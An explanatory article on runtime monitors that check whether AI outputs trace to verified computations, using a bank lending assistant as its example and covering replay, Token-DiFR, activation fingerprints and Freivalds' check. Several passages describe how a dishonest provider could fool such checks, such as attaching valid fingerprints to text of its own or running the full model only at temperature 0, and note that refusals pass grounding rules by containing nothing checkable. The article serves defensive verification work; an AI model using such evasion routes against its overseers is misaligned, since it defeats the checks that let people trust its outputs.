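# Runtime monitors that check whether an AI output can be traced to a verified computation

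## What the monitor checks and where it stands

A runtime monitor for AI outputs is a program, sometimes with dedicated hardware, that checks an AI system's output before anything acts on it. Some of these monitors check only whether the output is traceable, meaning that evidence ties it to a verified computation. A computation is verified if someone has checked its program, inputs and execution by a stated method, such as proof, testing or a rerun on trusted equipment. A traceable output can still be wrong, because the monitor provides evidence only about where it came from.

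### From input to action

For example, a bank might run its lending assistant on a large language model. Serving software gives the applicant's file to the model. This software also loads the model's weights, formats the request and selects the words of the reply. The model can call tools, which are ordinary programs such as a calculator or a database query, and it receives their results as text. It then writes an answer, which a gate holds until the monitor returns one of three verdicts: pass, flag or cannot tell. After a pass, the answer goes to a loan officer or a payment system. After a flag, the bank uses a fallback, such as a simpler verified program or a human decision. The decision chain is the whole sequence of steps, by software and by people, that leads from the output to an action. The bank must also decide in advance what to do when the verdict is "cannot tell", since sending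 every such answer to a person may cost more than the assistant saves.

A monitor's verdict has no effect unless something in the running system enforces it. An opinion article from ISACA, a professional association for information systems auditors, distinguishes the point where a system decides whether an action may proceed from the point where it enforces that decision. Its author argues that many companies can already score a risk or detect an anomaly, but their workflows continue anyway because they have no enforcement point. Enforcement can happen at retrieval, at a tool call, during response assembly or at the outbound action. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, built a gate that tests each proposed tool call against written rules before the call runs. They also warn that stopping an agent partway through a multi-step transaction can leave the system in an inconsistent state,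 which is a reason to put the gate before the first irreversible step.

Every such monitor has a trusted substrate, which is the hardware, software and cryptographic keys it relies on without rechecking them at each output. For the bank, this might include the calculator's server and record store, and the monitor's own code. The monitor does not protect against a fault in any of these.

### Three questions about one loan figure

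Suppose the assistant calls an affordability calculator, which returns 1,240 a month as the most the applicant can repay. The assistant then swaps two digits and writes to the loan officer that the applicant can afford 1,420. The sentence reads as fluently as the correct one would.

Whether a monitor catches the error depends on what it checks. An identity check tests whether the approved model and program ran. An input check tests whether they ran on the stated inputs, here the right applicant's file. A content check tests whether the statements in the answer come from a recorded computation. The identity and input checks both pass, because the approved model did write 1,420 and was given the right file. Only the content check fails, because the calculator's record holds 1,240. Even a mathematical proof that this exact model produced these exact words would not detect the mistake.

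In the reverse case, the calculator's formula wrongly omits repayments on existing loans. The applicant already repays 300 a month, so the right figure is 940, but the calculator returns 1,240. The assistant copies that number exactly, so all three checks pass. The bank may even have tested the calculator without finding the error, if the testers worked from the same mistaken specification.

| What happened | Approved model and program ran? | On the stated inputs? | Figure comes from the calculator's record? | Figure right? |
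|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant writes 1,420 instead of 1,240 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Assistant never calls the calculator and happens to guess 1,240 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Provider substitutes a cheaper model, which copies 1,240 correctly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Serving software loads another applicant's file | Yes | No | Yes | No, except by luck |
| Calculator omits existing loans and the assistant copies its result | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

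In experiments as well as in invented cases, an answer can be traceable but wrong, or correct but untraceable. Elkoussy and Perez asked three language models where particular functions and classes sit in 16 public Python code repositories, and gave them tools for listing directories and reading files. An answer counted as grounded when every file path, identifier and number in it appeared in some tool output. With an ordinary prompt, the largest model, Qwen3.5-397B, answered 49.7% of the questions correctly but grounded none of its answers. For the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, 48.4% of answers were grounded but wrong. A gate that blocked ungrounded answers would have blocked every correct answer from the larger model and let through many wrong ones from the smaller.

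The same experiment showed that refusals satisfy the rule automatically because they contain nothing to look up. A stricter prompt drew more grounded answers from the larger models, but most of the extra ones were refusals. A monitor with a "cannot tell" verdict can give refusals that verdict instead of passing them. Elkoussy and Perez add that following a badly specified procedure perfectly does not make the procedure safe, and the wrong-formula case is an example of this.

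### Runtime verification

The grounding rule is a property of one run of a program. Checking such a property while the program runs is called runtime verification. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace, the record of a run so far, and yields a verdict. Runtime verification examines only the executions that take place, whereas model checking, an older technique, examines every execution that a model of the system allows. Runtime verification therefore works on a black box for which no model exists, but it has what *Introduction to Runtime Verification* (Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, 2018) calls limited execution coverage. Leucker and Schallhart argue for at least three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. If the rule is that nothing bad may happen before a system has initialised, the verdict becomes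 permanently false if something bad happens first and permanently true if initialisation does. Until then, it is inconclusive. An output monitor's "cannot tell" resembles this inconclusive verdict, but it usually results from missing evidence, such as when a tool keeps no records, and waiting for more events does not supply that evidence.

### Filters, detectors and logs

People easily confuse traceability monitors with other run-time safeguards for AI systems, of which content filters are the most familiar. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, distinguishes filtering for forbidden words or patterns from enforcing the constraints of a domain. A word filter would let 1,420 through. A domain constraint, such as a ceiling on repayments as a share of income, might stop 14,200 but would probably let 1,420 through because it is a plausible figure. Both methods check whether the answer is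 acceptable on its face, and neither compares it with the calculation that should have produced it.

Neural networks tend to fail on data unlike their training data, and detectors of unfamiliar inputs are meant to catch these cases. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of systems that find polyps in medical images and miss more of them after a change of hospital or lighting. No labelled answers are available at run time, so these detectors look for signals in the network's internal representation of an input that tend to go with poor performance, and raise an alarm that can trigger a fallback. In the lending assistant, such a detector would miss a garbled figure for an ordinary applicant and might raise an alarm over a correct figure for an unusual one.

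Logging comes closest, because a traceability monitor needs records to work from. The ISACA article treats logs as a way to investigate a bad answer after it has gone out. A record of events is also not necessarily evidence for a claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, points out that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. The bank's log might show that the calculator ran at 10:02 and that the assistant answered at 10:03. The order of the entries does not establish that the figure in the answer matches the one in the record, so a person or program still has to compare them.

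Wang and colleagues also grade records by how well they resist later alteration: merely logged, tamper-evident, or attested, meaning that hardware or software certifies them with a signature. The descriptions of the observability and provenance systems they reviewed mention no signing, tamper evidence, or attestation. Without such protections, users of a log have to trust whoever keeps it. The survey is curated, and Wang and colleagues do not claim to have found every system, so better-protected logs may exist.

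### Why an output fails to trace

An output can be impossible to trace to a verified computation because of an accidental fault, because the model made something up, or because somebody tampered with the process. The cause matters when designing a monitor, because a check that works well against a software bug may do nothing against a dishonest provider.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail three separate bugs that degraded answers from its Claude models in August and September 2025. From 5 August, one bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in that period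 had at least one message misrouted.

A second, unrelated fault came from a misconfiguration on 25 August of servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave high probability to words that did not belong, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and obvious syntax errors appeared in code.

The remaining bug was in a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. In December 2024, engineers noticed that their TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable next word, and they added a workaround. They removed it in late August 2025, believing they had fixed the root cause. The removal exposed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate operation for finding the most probable words. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this operation returned completely wrong results. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected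 it in two other models. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on verifying the output of AI services, describes the stray characters and the dropped words as one bug, but according to Anthropic they had different causes.

There is no evidence in this account that the model weights were wrong. A monitor that compared only a fingerprint of the weights would have passed the affected answers, so the "approved program" in the identity question has to include the server's configuration and the compiled code. Leucker's article in *ERCIM News* lists compiler bugs among the reasons a program may behave differently at run time from what its designers expect, and a compiler bug had that effect here.

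Anthropic's ordinary quality tests missed the degradation, in part because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that would have helped. The compiler bug also appeared and disappeared with unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were switched on. Replay means running the computation again on trusted equipment and comparing the results. It does not depend on quality scores and might have found the problem sooner, though this would have depended largely on the equipment. The faulty operation gave correct results on ordinary processors, so a replay there could have disagreed with the served answer, while a replay through the same compiler on the same chips could have repeated the error.

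A similar problem affects Kimi K2 across many companies. Its developer, the Chinese firm Moonshot AI, publishes the model's weights, and other providers sell access to it. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) states that performance is inconsistent across these vendors and that customers have no easy way to check it. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* page, Moonshot's test sends a fixed set of prompts to a vendor and compares the resulting tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service. Karvonen and colleagues report that some vendors reached only 61–72% similarity on this rather coarse comparison.

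Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, a later account released with the K2.6 model, traces a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores to wrong decoding settings, which control how randomly the serving software picks each word. Even after enforcing the right settings, the developers saw a stark contrast on one benchmark between a third-party service and their own. They then tested various providers and called the difference widespread. Formatting can matter too. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an article on running K2 with that open-source serving program, advises using versions of the model with updated chat templates, the patterns that turn a conversation into the text the model reads.

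Moonshot has a commercial interest in the Kimi comparison because it sells the service that it uses as the standard, although publishing the test lets others repeat it. The result is also a score for a vendor over many prompts, so it could help the bank choose a provider but could not stop the one answer that contains 1,420.

That answer is an example of model fabrication, which can occur even when every server is working correctly. The model may have garbled a number it was given or made one up, and the gate does not need to distinguish between the two. In the repository experiment, correct answers under the ordinary prompt fell from 52.0% to 24.0% as the repositories became less popular. Elkoussy and Perez take this as a sign that the models were recalling training data, though popular repositories also differ in size and complexity. If they are right, recall would help little in lending,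 because a new applicant's finances are unlikely to be in any training set.

Asking the model to cite its source helps only if something checks the citation. Wang and colleagues rank such self-reports as the weakest links, below those that the runtime software records itself. The verification rules in *TRACER* (2026), a system for agents that use several tools, require that the cited tool call took place, that the quoted source text comes from that call's result, and that the model's sentence fairly quotes or condenses that text. A receipt, which is a signed record that the tool's own software makes, is stronger evidence than the model's account of what it did.

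Deliberate tampering adds an opponent who can study the check. A provider might bill for the approved model and run a cheaper one, or an insider might edit the calculator's record to match 1,420. The Kimi comparison cannot distinguish substituting a cheaper model from carelessness, because a vendor that stores the weights at lower precision to save money and a vendor with a faulty configuration can both score badly. Karvonen and colleagues describe a subtler attack on verification methods in which the provider sends compact fingerprints of the model's internal values along with the text. A dishonest provider could write any text, run the approved model over it to compute matching fingerprints, and obtain a perfect score, because the fingerprints don't prove that the model generated the text. Tampering also affects who should keep the evidence. A provider's own log may be enough to catch a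 transposed digit, but a bank that suspects the provider needs records that the provider cannot rewrite.

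## Running the computation again and comparing

Replay is a simple way to check the bank's affordability calculator, which performs a few fixed steps of arithmetic. The same file gives the same figure every time, so any difference is a reason to hold the answer. Language models are harder to replay because the same model can produce different text for the same request even when nothing has gone wrong. A monitor that required identical text would therefore flag sound answers. One remedy is to make the serving software do its arithmetic in exactly the same way every time. Another is to allow small differences and measure whether each one is too large to be harmless.

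### Why the same request can give different text

Part of the variation is deliberate. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software picks one token. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the token with the highest logit, so repeated runs should produce the same text. Engineers call this greedy decoding.

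Two runs of the same model on the same prompt often do not produce the same output. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes a test in which the model Qwen3-235B was given the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The test produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and the other 8 as New York City. Both are correct, but each token depends on the ones before it, so one early difference can change the rest of the text.

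This happens because computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

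On a graphics processor (GPU), that order can depend on how busy the server is. A GPU divides long sums among many small processors, and how it divides them depends on the amount of work. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sum of four numbers. When one request is alone, the GPU gives two numbers to each of two processors and then adds the partial sums. When four requests arrive together, there is enough work to keep the processors busy without splitting any sum, so one processor adds all four numbers in a row. Servers handle requests in batches to save time, and batch size depends on how many other people are using the service. One customer's answer can therefore change because of other customers' requests, even though no information passes between them.

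Many engineers had instead blamed parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab tested this by running one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, and every result was identical to the last bit. A server given exactly the same set of requests would repeat its answers exactly, but a single customer cannot arrange this because they don't control the other requests. Servers that use ordinary processors or Google's TPUs have the same problem.

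Besides varying the batch size, a server may cut a long prompt into pieces of different sizes, reuse stored results from an earlier request, or compute several tokens at once instead of one at a time (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026, *Vosti*). Each of these choices can change the order of the additions. Different hardware can also change it. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025), in *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability*, generated text on one Nvidia GPU model and tried to reproduce it on another, and the check failed although nobody had tampered with anything.

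Some model designs can amplify small numerical differences. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts. When two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the router picks and so send the token through a different sub-network. Karvonen and colleagues add that limits on each expert's capacity can make the choice depend on the other requests in the batch.

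### Making the server repeatable

If a server always did the same arithmetic in the same order, a verifier could run the model again and require an exact match. Thinking Machines Lab worked towards this by rewriting kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a GPU. Its batch-invariant kernels add a request's numbers in the same order however many other requests share the batch. Only the operations that add up long lists need the change: matrix multiplication, a normalisation step, and attention, in which each token draws on the tokens before it. For attention over 1,000 earlier tokens, an ordinary kernel might split the tokens into four parts of 250 if four processors are free. The rewritten kernel always uses parts of 256, with a last part of 232, so the order of addition stays the same when the number of free processors changes. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers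 about Feynman were identical.

Deterministic kernels are slower, because a kernel with a fixed order cannot use the fastest method for each batch. In the company's test, 1,000 short answers from a small model took 26 seconds with ordinary kernels and 42 seconds with the faster of its two deterministic versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the developers of SGLang, an open-source serving program, cut the average slowdown to about 34%. They still recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility, and it did not support mixture-of-experts models at the time.

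Measurements from 2026 cover a much wider range. Zhao and colleagues timed one generation step for a batch of 32 requests at 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels and 88.4 with batch-invariant ones. In their tests, the batch-invariant kernels cut a server's throughput by up to 74%. In *LLM-42* (2026), throughput fell by 56% when only one of 11 requests needed a deterministic answer, because the whole batch then had to use the slower kernels. A bank that needed deterministic answers would therefore slow down the other customers on a shared server. *EigenAI* (2026) reports only about 1.8% added delay on Nvidia's Hopper chips, measured by the system's own developers. The models, chips and workloads differ too much for these figures to give a single estimate of the overhead.

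Zhao and colleagues built a faster system, CoRun. Most standard kernels give a request the same result in any position within a batch, as long as the batch size stays the same, so CoRun keeps most of these fast kernels and controls the batch size. It processes each prompt alone, then pads the batch to a fixed size with dummy entries while generating answers. This reduced the generation step from 88.4 milliseconds to 32.6. CoRun guarantees identical results only on identical hardware, software and numerical formats, so it doesn't help a verifier with different GPUs.

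Deterministic modes also do not always reproduce results exactly. A server generates an answer one token at a time (decode), but a verifier that already has the finished answer can process all its tokens in a single pass (prefill), which is much more efficient. The mathematics is the same, but the order of the additions may differ. Qin and colleagues compared decode with prefill in the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, using two small models. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode gave identical logits in all 384 comparisons. SGLang's mode did too with one attention kernel, but with another only 3 of 384 matched, although that kernel had passed every test that varied the batch. With Gemma 3 4B, depending on the attention kernel, vLLM's mode matched in 5 or 192 cases and SGLang's in 5 or 3.

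These comparisons counted a difference in the last bit of one logit as a failure, although most such differences would not change the chosen token. Still, they show that a setting called "deterministic" does not guarantee that exact replay will work for a gate's model. vLLM's *batch invariance* documentation lists a multi-GPU operation that the mode does not yet cover for certain tensor sizes, though this affects none of the models its developers have validated.

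Qin and colleagues built their own serving engine, Vosti, and produced a machine-checked proof that batching, caching and scheduling cannot change its logits. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generates tokens faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode. The proof assumes that the compiler is correct, so the compiler is part of the trusted substrate. Their definition of determinism does not require correctness, so an engine that produces the same wrong logits every time can still satisfy it.

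Exact matching therefore suits an organisation that controls both the original run and the check, such as a bank that runs an open model on its own servers and keeps an identical machine for checking. When the provider uses different chips from the verifier or its own serving software, the verifier has to allow for some difference between the two results.

### Scoring the difference with Token-DiFR

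Token-DiFR, the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, measures how far each token in an answer departs from what a trusted copy of the model would have produced. The provider and the verifier first agree on a specification of the model's weights, numerical precision, temperature and any filters that remove unlikely tokens. They also share a random seed, a starting number that makes a random number generator produce the same sequence every time.

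Most serving software picks tokens by Gumbel-Max sampling. The software draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution for every token in the vocabulary. It multiplies this noise by the temperature, adds it to the token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. Over many draws, each token's frequency matches the probability the model gives it. Anyone who knows the seed can recreate the noise, so rounding is the only legitimate reason for the rerun to pick a different token.

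The check then runs as follows:

1. The customer sends the prompt with a seed, and the provider uses that seed to generate the answer.
2. The verifier takes the prompt, the seed and the finished answer, and runs the trusted model over the whole text in one pass. This yields the logits for every position.
3. For each position, the verifier recreates the noise, adds it to the logits and finds the token that it would have picked.
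4. It scores the provider's token by how far its total falls short of the winning total.
5. It averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold set from honest runs.

The score at one position, with *T* for the temperature, is:

score = (logit of the verifier's token + *T* × its noise) − (logit of the provider's token + *T* × its noise)

Here is an example with three candidate tokens at temperature 1.

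| Token | Logit | Noise | Total | Score if the provider claims it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 1.9 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 0 |
| C | −1.2 | 0.2 | −1.0 | 3.4 |

The verifier would pick B. If the answer contains A, the score is only 0.1, because the two tokens nearly tied. Slightly different rounding on the provider's hardware might have given logits of 2.06 and 1.85, and A would then have won by 2.36 to 2.35. Rounding could hardly explain C, which is 3.4 behind. In the honest runs with Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than one in 10,000 tokens with a finite score were more than 2 behind.

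The verifier checks each token of the finished answer given the provider's own earlier tokens, so a harmless difference affects the score at only one position. This avoids the problem in the Feynman test. If the verifier generated its own answer, one near-tie could lead to a different text, and nothing after that point would be comparable. Prefill also processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generation, according to Karvonen and colleagues.

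Serving software often filters out all but the most likely tokens before picking one. If the provider's token is missing from the verifier's shortlist, the score is infinite, and the verifier replaces it with a fixed maximum. This happened to about 4 in 10,000 tokens in the honest Llama runs. If such tokens fall at random, a gate that flags every answer containing one would wrongly flag about 11% of sound 300-token answers.

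### How well the scores separate honest and faulty services

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 2,000 prompts and up to 512 tokens per answer. They ran each model in nine configurations. The reference used vLLM on one type of GPU, and four legitimate variants used a different GPU type, number of GPUs or serving software. The other four each had one fault: weights stored at 4-bit precision, an 8-bit attention cache, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or the wrong seed. The paper reports testing about a million tokens per configuration, but its tables show between 0.4 and 0.8 million.

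The headline result is that over 98% of tokens match exactly between an honest provider and the verifier. Where they differ, usually only two or three tokens are possible, so a dishonest provider has little room to steer the text under these conditions. The two 8B models fit this result, matching on about 99% of tokens. The 30B model matched on 99.9% with identical equipment, but on only 97% when the provider used an older GPU type and 95% when it used the HuggingFace software.

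Faulty services also matched on most tokens. With 4-bit weights, 92–93% of tokens were the same. Even with the wrong seed, 76–85% were, because many tokens are so predictable that the noise rarely changes them. The verifier therefore needs to compare many tokens to tell a faulty service from a correct one.

The paper measures detection by the chance that a random faulty batch of tokens scores worse than a random correctly generated one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For 4-bit weights in the 30B model, this figure reached 0.9993 at 300 tokens. The table shows a stricter measure for the same model that counts only thresholds with a false-alarm rate under 1%.

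| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Detection in the temperature column stays at chance because the honest baseline mixed different kinds of equipment, and the variation among honest services was larger than the effect of the fault. When the verifier used the same GPU type, number of GPUs and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the temperature change. Mixed equipment barely affected the two 8B models. Karvonen and colleagues could not tell whether the 30B model's noise came from its experts or from details of the software.

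They also had to decide which differences to treat as harmless. With the 30B model, the HuggingFace runs deviated as much as those with the 8-bit cache, which they had classed as a fault. They left the HuggingFace runs out of that model's baseline because including them would have hidden the fault. A bank would face the same decision. If it accepts every implementation said to run the approved model, its monitor will miss any fault no larger than the differences between those implementations.

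How the verifier combines scores also affects which faults it detects. In another test, the software picked at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time, a fault that resembles the occasional wrong words in Anthropic's service in 2025. The average score did not reveal this fault in the 30B model on mixed equipment, because it affected so few tokens. When the researchers counted only the most extreme scores, they separated faulty runs from correct ones perfectly with 10,000 tokens. They recommend running several detectors side by side.

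The main difficulty with using Token-DiFR as a gate is that a typical answer is too short. An answer of 100 tokens would reveal a wrong seed but not an 8-bit cache, so the gate would have to report "cannot tell" for subtle faults. Checking batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens verifies each batch as a whole but does not identify the bad answer in it. Token-DiFR is therefore better suited to auditing a service than to releasing single answers, and the bank would also need an alarm rule that combines many responses. Token-DiFR would not catch the lending assistant's 1,420 either, because the approved model did write that figure.

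### Using the method on real services

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues applied Token-DiFR to five companies that sold access to Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 500,000 tokens from each company at temperature 0, where sampling adds no noise and no shared seed is needed. Groq's score was close to the full-precision reference. SiliconFlow's score matched the 8-bit precision the company advertises. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra scored higher, which means their output diverged more.

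Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. The difference does not establish that their service was worse. A high score shows only that the provider and the verifier ran different computations, and a person then has to find out why. A bank therefore needs the provider's exact template before it can treat a mismatch as a fault.

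A dishonest provider could defeat this kind of spot check by running the full model at temperature 0 and a cheaper one for everything else. To check ordinary traffic, the verifier has to know how the provider picks tokens, and customers have to be able to set the seed. Otherwise the provider could try several seeds and keep the output it preferred. vLLM already accepts a seed with each request. Many services also speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. The researchers sketch a way to check this but did not test it. It would require the server to record how it arrived at each token.

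When no seed is available, a verifier can use cross-entropy, which measures how unlikely the provider's tokens are under the trusted model. It needs roughly five to ten times as much text to find faults such as reduced precision, and a provider can also evade it easily. In one experiment, researchers lowered the temperature of a 4-bit model until its average cross-entropy equalled that of the original. Detection by cross-entropy was then little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still worked well.

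### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

Tokens carry little information about the computation that produced them, because different computations often produce the same token. The numbers inside the model, called activations, differ even when the token is the same. In several methods, the provider therefore sends a compact fingerprint of its activations with each answer. The verifier runs the model over the same text, computes its own fingerprint and compares the two.

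In TOPLOC (Ong and colleagues, 2025), the provider records the values and positions of the 128 largest activations in the model's final layer and encodes them as a polynomial to save space. The verifier applies the same threshold to all models. Karvonen and colleagues say this threshold misses small deviations such as reduced precision, but they have an interest in the comparison because they propose a rival method, Activation-DiFR.

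In Activation-DiFR, the provider and the verifier use a shared seed to build the same random projection, which condenses thousands of activations into a few numbers. The provider sends its numbers, and the verifier measures the distance between them and its own. This works because random projections roughly preserve distances, so sets of activations that are far apart usually stay far apart after projection. The shared seed is used only for the projection, so the provider does not have to share the seed it uses to pick tokens.

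The fingerprints needed far less text than Token-DiFR did. For the 30B model, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with a score of 0.9997, or 0.985 on the stricter measure, and 16 to 20 tokens were enough for the 8-bit cache. With so few tokens needed, a gate could check each answer individually. The fingerprints also add little data. To detect the 8-bit cache with a score of 0.999, Activation-DiFR required about 0.3 bytes per token for Llama 3.1 8B, and TOPLOC required about 0.6. For the 30B model, when the two sides used different GPUs, the figures were 7 and 32 bytes. The provider has to change its software to record and send the fingerprints, whereas Token-DiFR needs only the text.

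A fingerprint shows only that running the approved model over this text gives these values. It does not show that the model generated the text, so a provider can attach valid fingerprints to text of its own. This limit also appeared in the tests, where Activation-DiFR did no better than chance, on the stricter measure, at detecting a wrong seed or a changed temperature, because both affect only the choice of tokens.

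Fingerprints still work against a provider that wants to save money by using a cheaper model. It would have to run the full model over the text to produce valid fingerprints, which would cancel the saving. Fingerprints offer little protection against someone who wants to change what the answer says and is willing to pay for the computation. A verifier worried about both can check the activations with fingerprints and the choice of tokens with Token-DiFR, as Karvonen and colleagues recommend for critical uses.

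### Replaying only part of an answer

Chong and colleagues make checking faster by regenerating only part of the answer. A validator gives the model the prompt and the beginning of the answer, lets it generate the next stretch, and compares this with the original. On their equipment, Llama 3 took 32.13 seconds to write a 792-token answer and 2.59 seconds to regenerate the last 50 tokens. They claim this makes checking more than twelve times faster.

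Most of the saving comes from leaving 94% of the answer unchecked. For the last 400 tokens, about half the text, checking was only 1.6 times as fast as writing the whole answer. The scheme therefore depends on picking segments at random and on having several validators who pick independently. If an answer has *k* segments, of which *f* have been altered, and each of *q* validators checks *r* segments, the chance of detection is:

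P(detect) = 1 − [C(*k* − *f*, *r*) / C(*k*, *r*)]^*q*

C(*k*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* segments out of *k*. The fraction in brackets is the chance that a single validator chooses only unaltered segments. If 2 of 20 segments are altered and each validator checks one, a validator misses the tampering 90% of the time. Five validators together have about a 41% chance of detecting it, and ten have about a 65% chance. If each of the ten checks two segments, the chance rises to 88%. Simulations with 10,000 trials per setting agreed closely with the formula, though they tested only the random choice of segments and involved no real tampering with a model's output.

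Ten validators that check two segments each replay 20 segments in total, as much text as the whole answer, yet they still miss the tampering about 11% of the time because some pick the same segments. One validator that replayed the whole answer would do about as much work and always catch the tampering. Splitting the check among validators makes sense when many parties each want to contribute a little, as in the setting Chong and colleagues have in mind, a network of AI agents that do not trust one another. A bank with its own checking server would do better with a single prefill pass over the complete answer, which covers every token and runs faster than generation.

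Checking random segments also catches some kinds of tampering more reliably than others. A provider that substitutes a cheaper model changes nearly every segment, so almost any check can expose the substitution. An insider who changes one repayment figure alters only one segment in 20, and ten validators checking two random segments each would find the change 65% of the time.

The method also needs an exact match, so both sides must have the same hardware and software. Chong and colleagues assume that a replayed segment will then always agree, but they report no measurements of how often it does. Their validator reads the beginning of the answer in one pass, whereas the original model generated it token by token. Qin and colleagues found that these two approaches can produce different logits even on a single GPU, so an operator should measure the rate of benign mismatches before relying on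 the scheme.

### Testing a service without the weights or the seed

Customers often have neither the model's weights nor control over the seed, but they can still collect many answers and compare them statistically with answers from a source they trust. Gao, Liang and Guestrin call this model equality testing. As Karvonen and colleagues describe it, the tester sends prompts to both services and compares only the resulting texts, character by character or token by token. If answers from different services resemble each other less than answers from the same service do, the two services are probably running different models or settings. The bank could take its trusted sample from the developer's own service, but it would then be relying on the developer to run its own model properly.

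A related test by Zhu and colleagues needs a local copy of the model but no shared seed. For each prompt, the tester draws one answer from the service and usually 100 from the local copy, then ranks the service's answer among them by the probability the local model assigns it. If the service runs the same model, the ranks should spread evenly over many prompts, so an uneven spread points to a substitution. They report that the test could not reliably tell a model with 8-bit weights from the original. Karvonen and colleagues detected that change within a few thousand tokens, using a single pass per answer instead of 100 reference generations, but they needed the seed or greedy decoding.

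Tests of this kind leave a dishonest provider more freedom, because many different texts fit the same distribution. They also evaluate a service over many prompts rather than checking any single answer. A customer of a model whose weights are secret could therefore use one to audit the provider occasionally, but the gate would need other evidence for each answer. The provider could supply that evidence as a cryptographic proof, which would keep the weights secret but take far more computation than replay.

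## Cryptographic proofs that a given model produced a given output

A cryptographic proof is a file that the provider attaches to an answer and the bank checks with an ordinary program. If the check succeeds, the bank has strong grounds to believe that a particular model produced this answer from this prompt. The check takes less computation than a full replay.

### How a check can cost less than the computation

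Most of a language model's arithmetic is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check such a product without repeating the multiplication. For example, the product of A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]] is [[19, 22], [43, 50]], but a server might return a matrix C whose last entry is 51 instead of 50. The checker multiplies a random vector *r* by B and then by A, and compares the result with C times *r*. If C is right, the two always agree.

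| *r* | B*r* | A(B*r*) | C*r* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error exposed |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |

The vector (1, 0) misses the error because it multiplies the faulty column by zero. If each entry of *r* is 0 or 1 with equal chance, half of all vectors miss this error, and a wrong product of any size escapes detection at most half the time. This is because a wrong entry in C is multiplied by one random number, and once the other random numbers are fixed, at most one of its two values can cancel the error in that row.

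Repeating the test with fresh vectors cuts the miss rate quickly. With ten vectors, the test misses a wrong product at most once in 1,024 times, and with twenty, about once in a million. Using a larger range of random values also lowers the miss rate, even with a single vector. If each entry can take 1,000 values, the rate is at most 1 in 1,000. Proof systems often use a range of about 2^64 values, which makes a miss practically impossible.

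How much Freivalds' test reduces the work depends on the size of the matrices. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices by the ordinary method takes *n*³ multiplications, while the test takes 3*n*². In the small example above, the ordinary method takes 8 and the test takes 12, so the test is slower than redoing the calculation. For *n* = 4,096, the ordinary method takes about 69 billion and the test about 50 million.

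The checker must keep *r* secret until the server returns C. A server with advance access to *r* = (1, 0) could put any numbers in the second column and still pass the check.

### From one product to a whole answer

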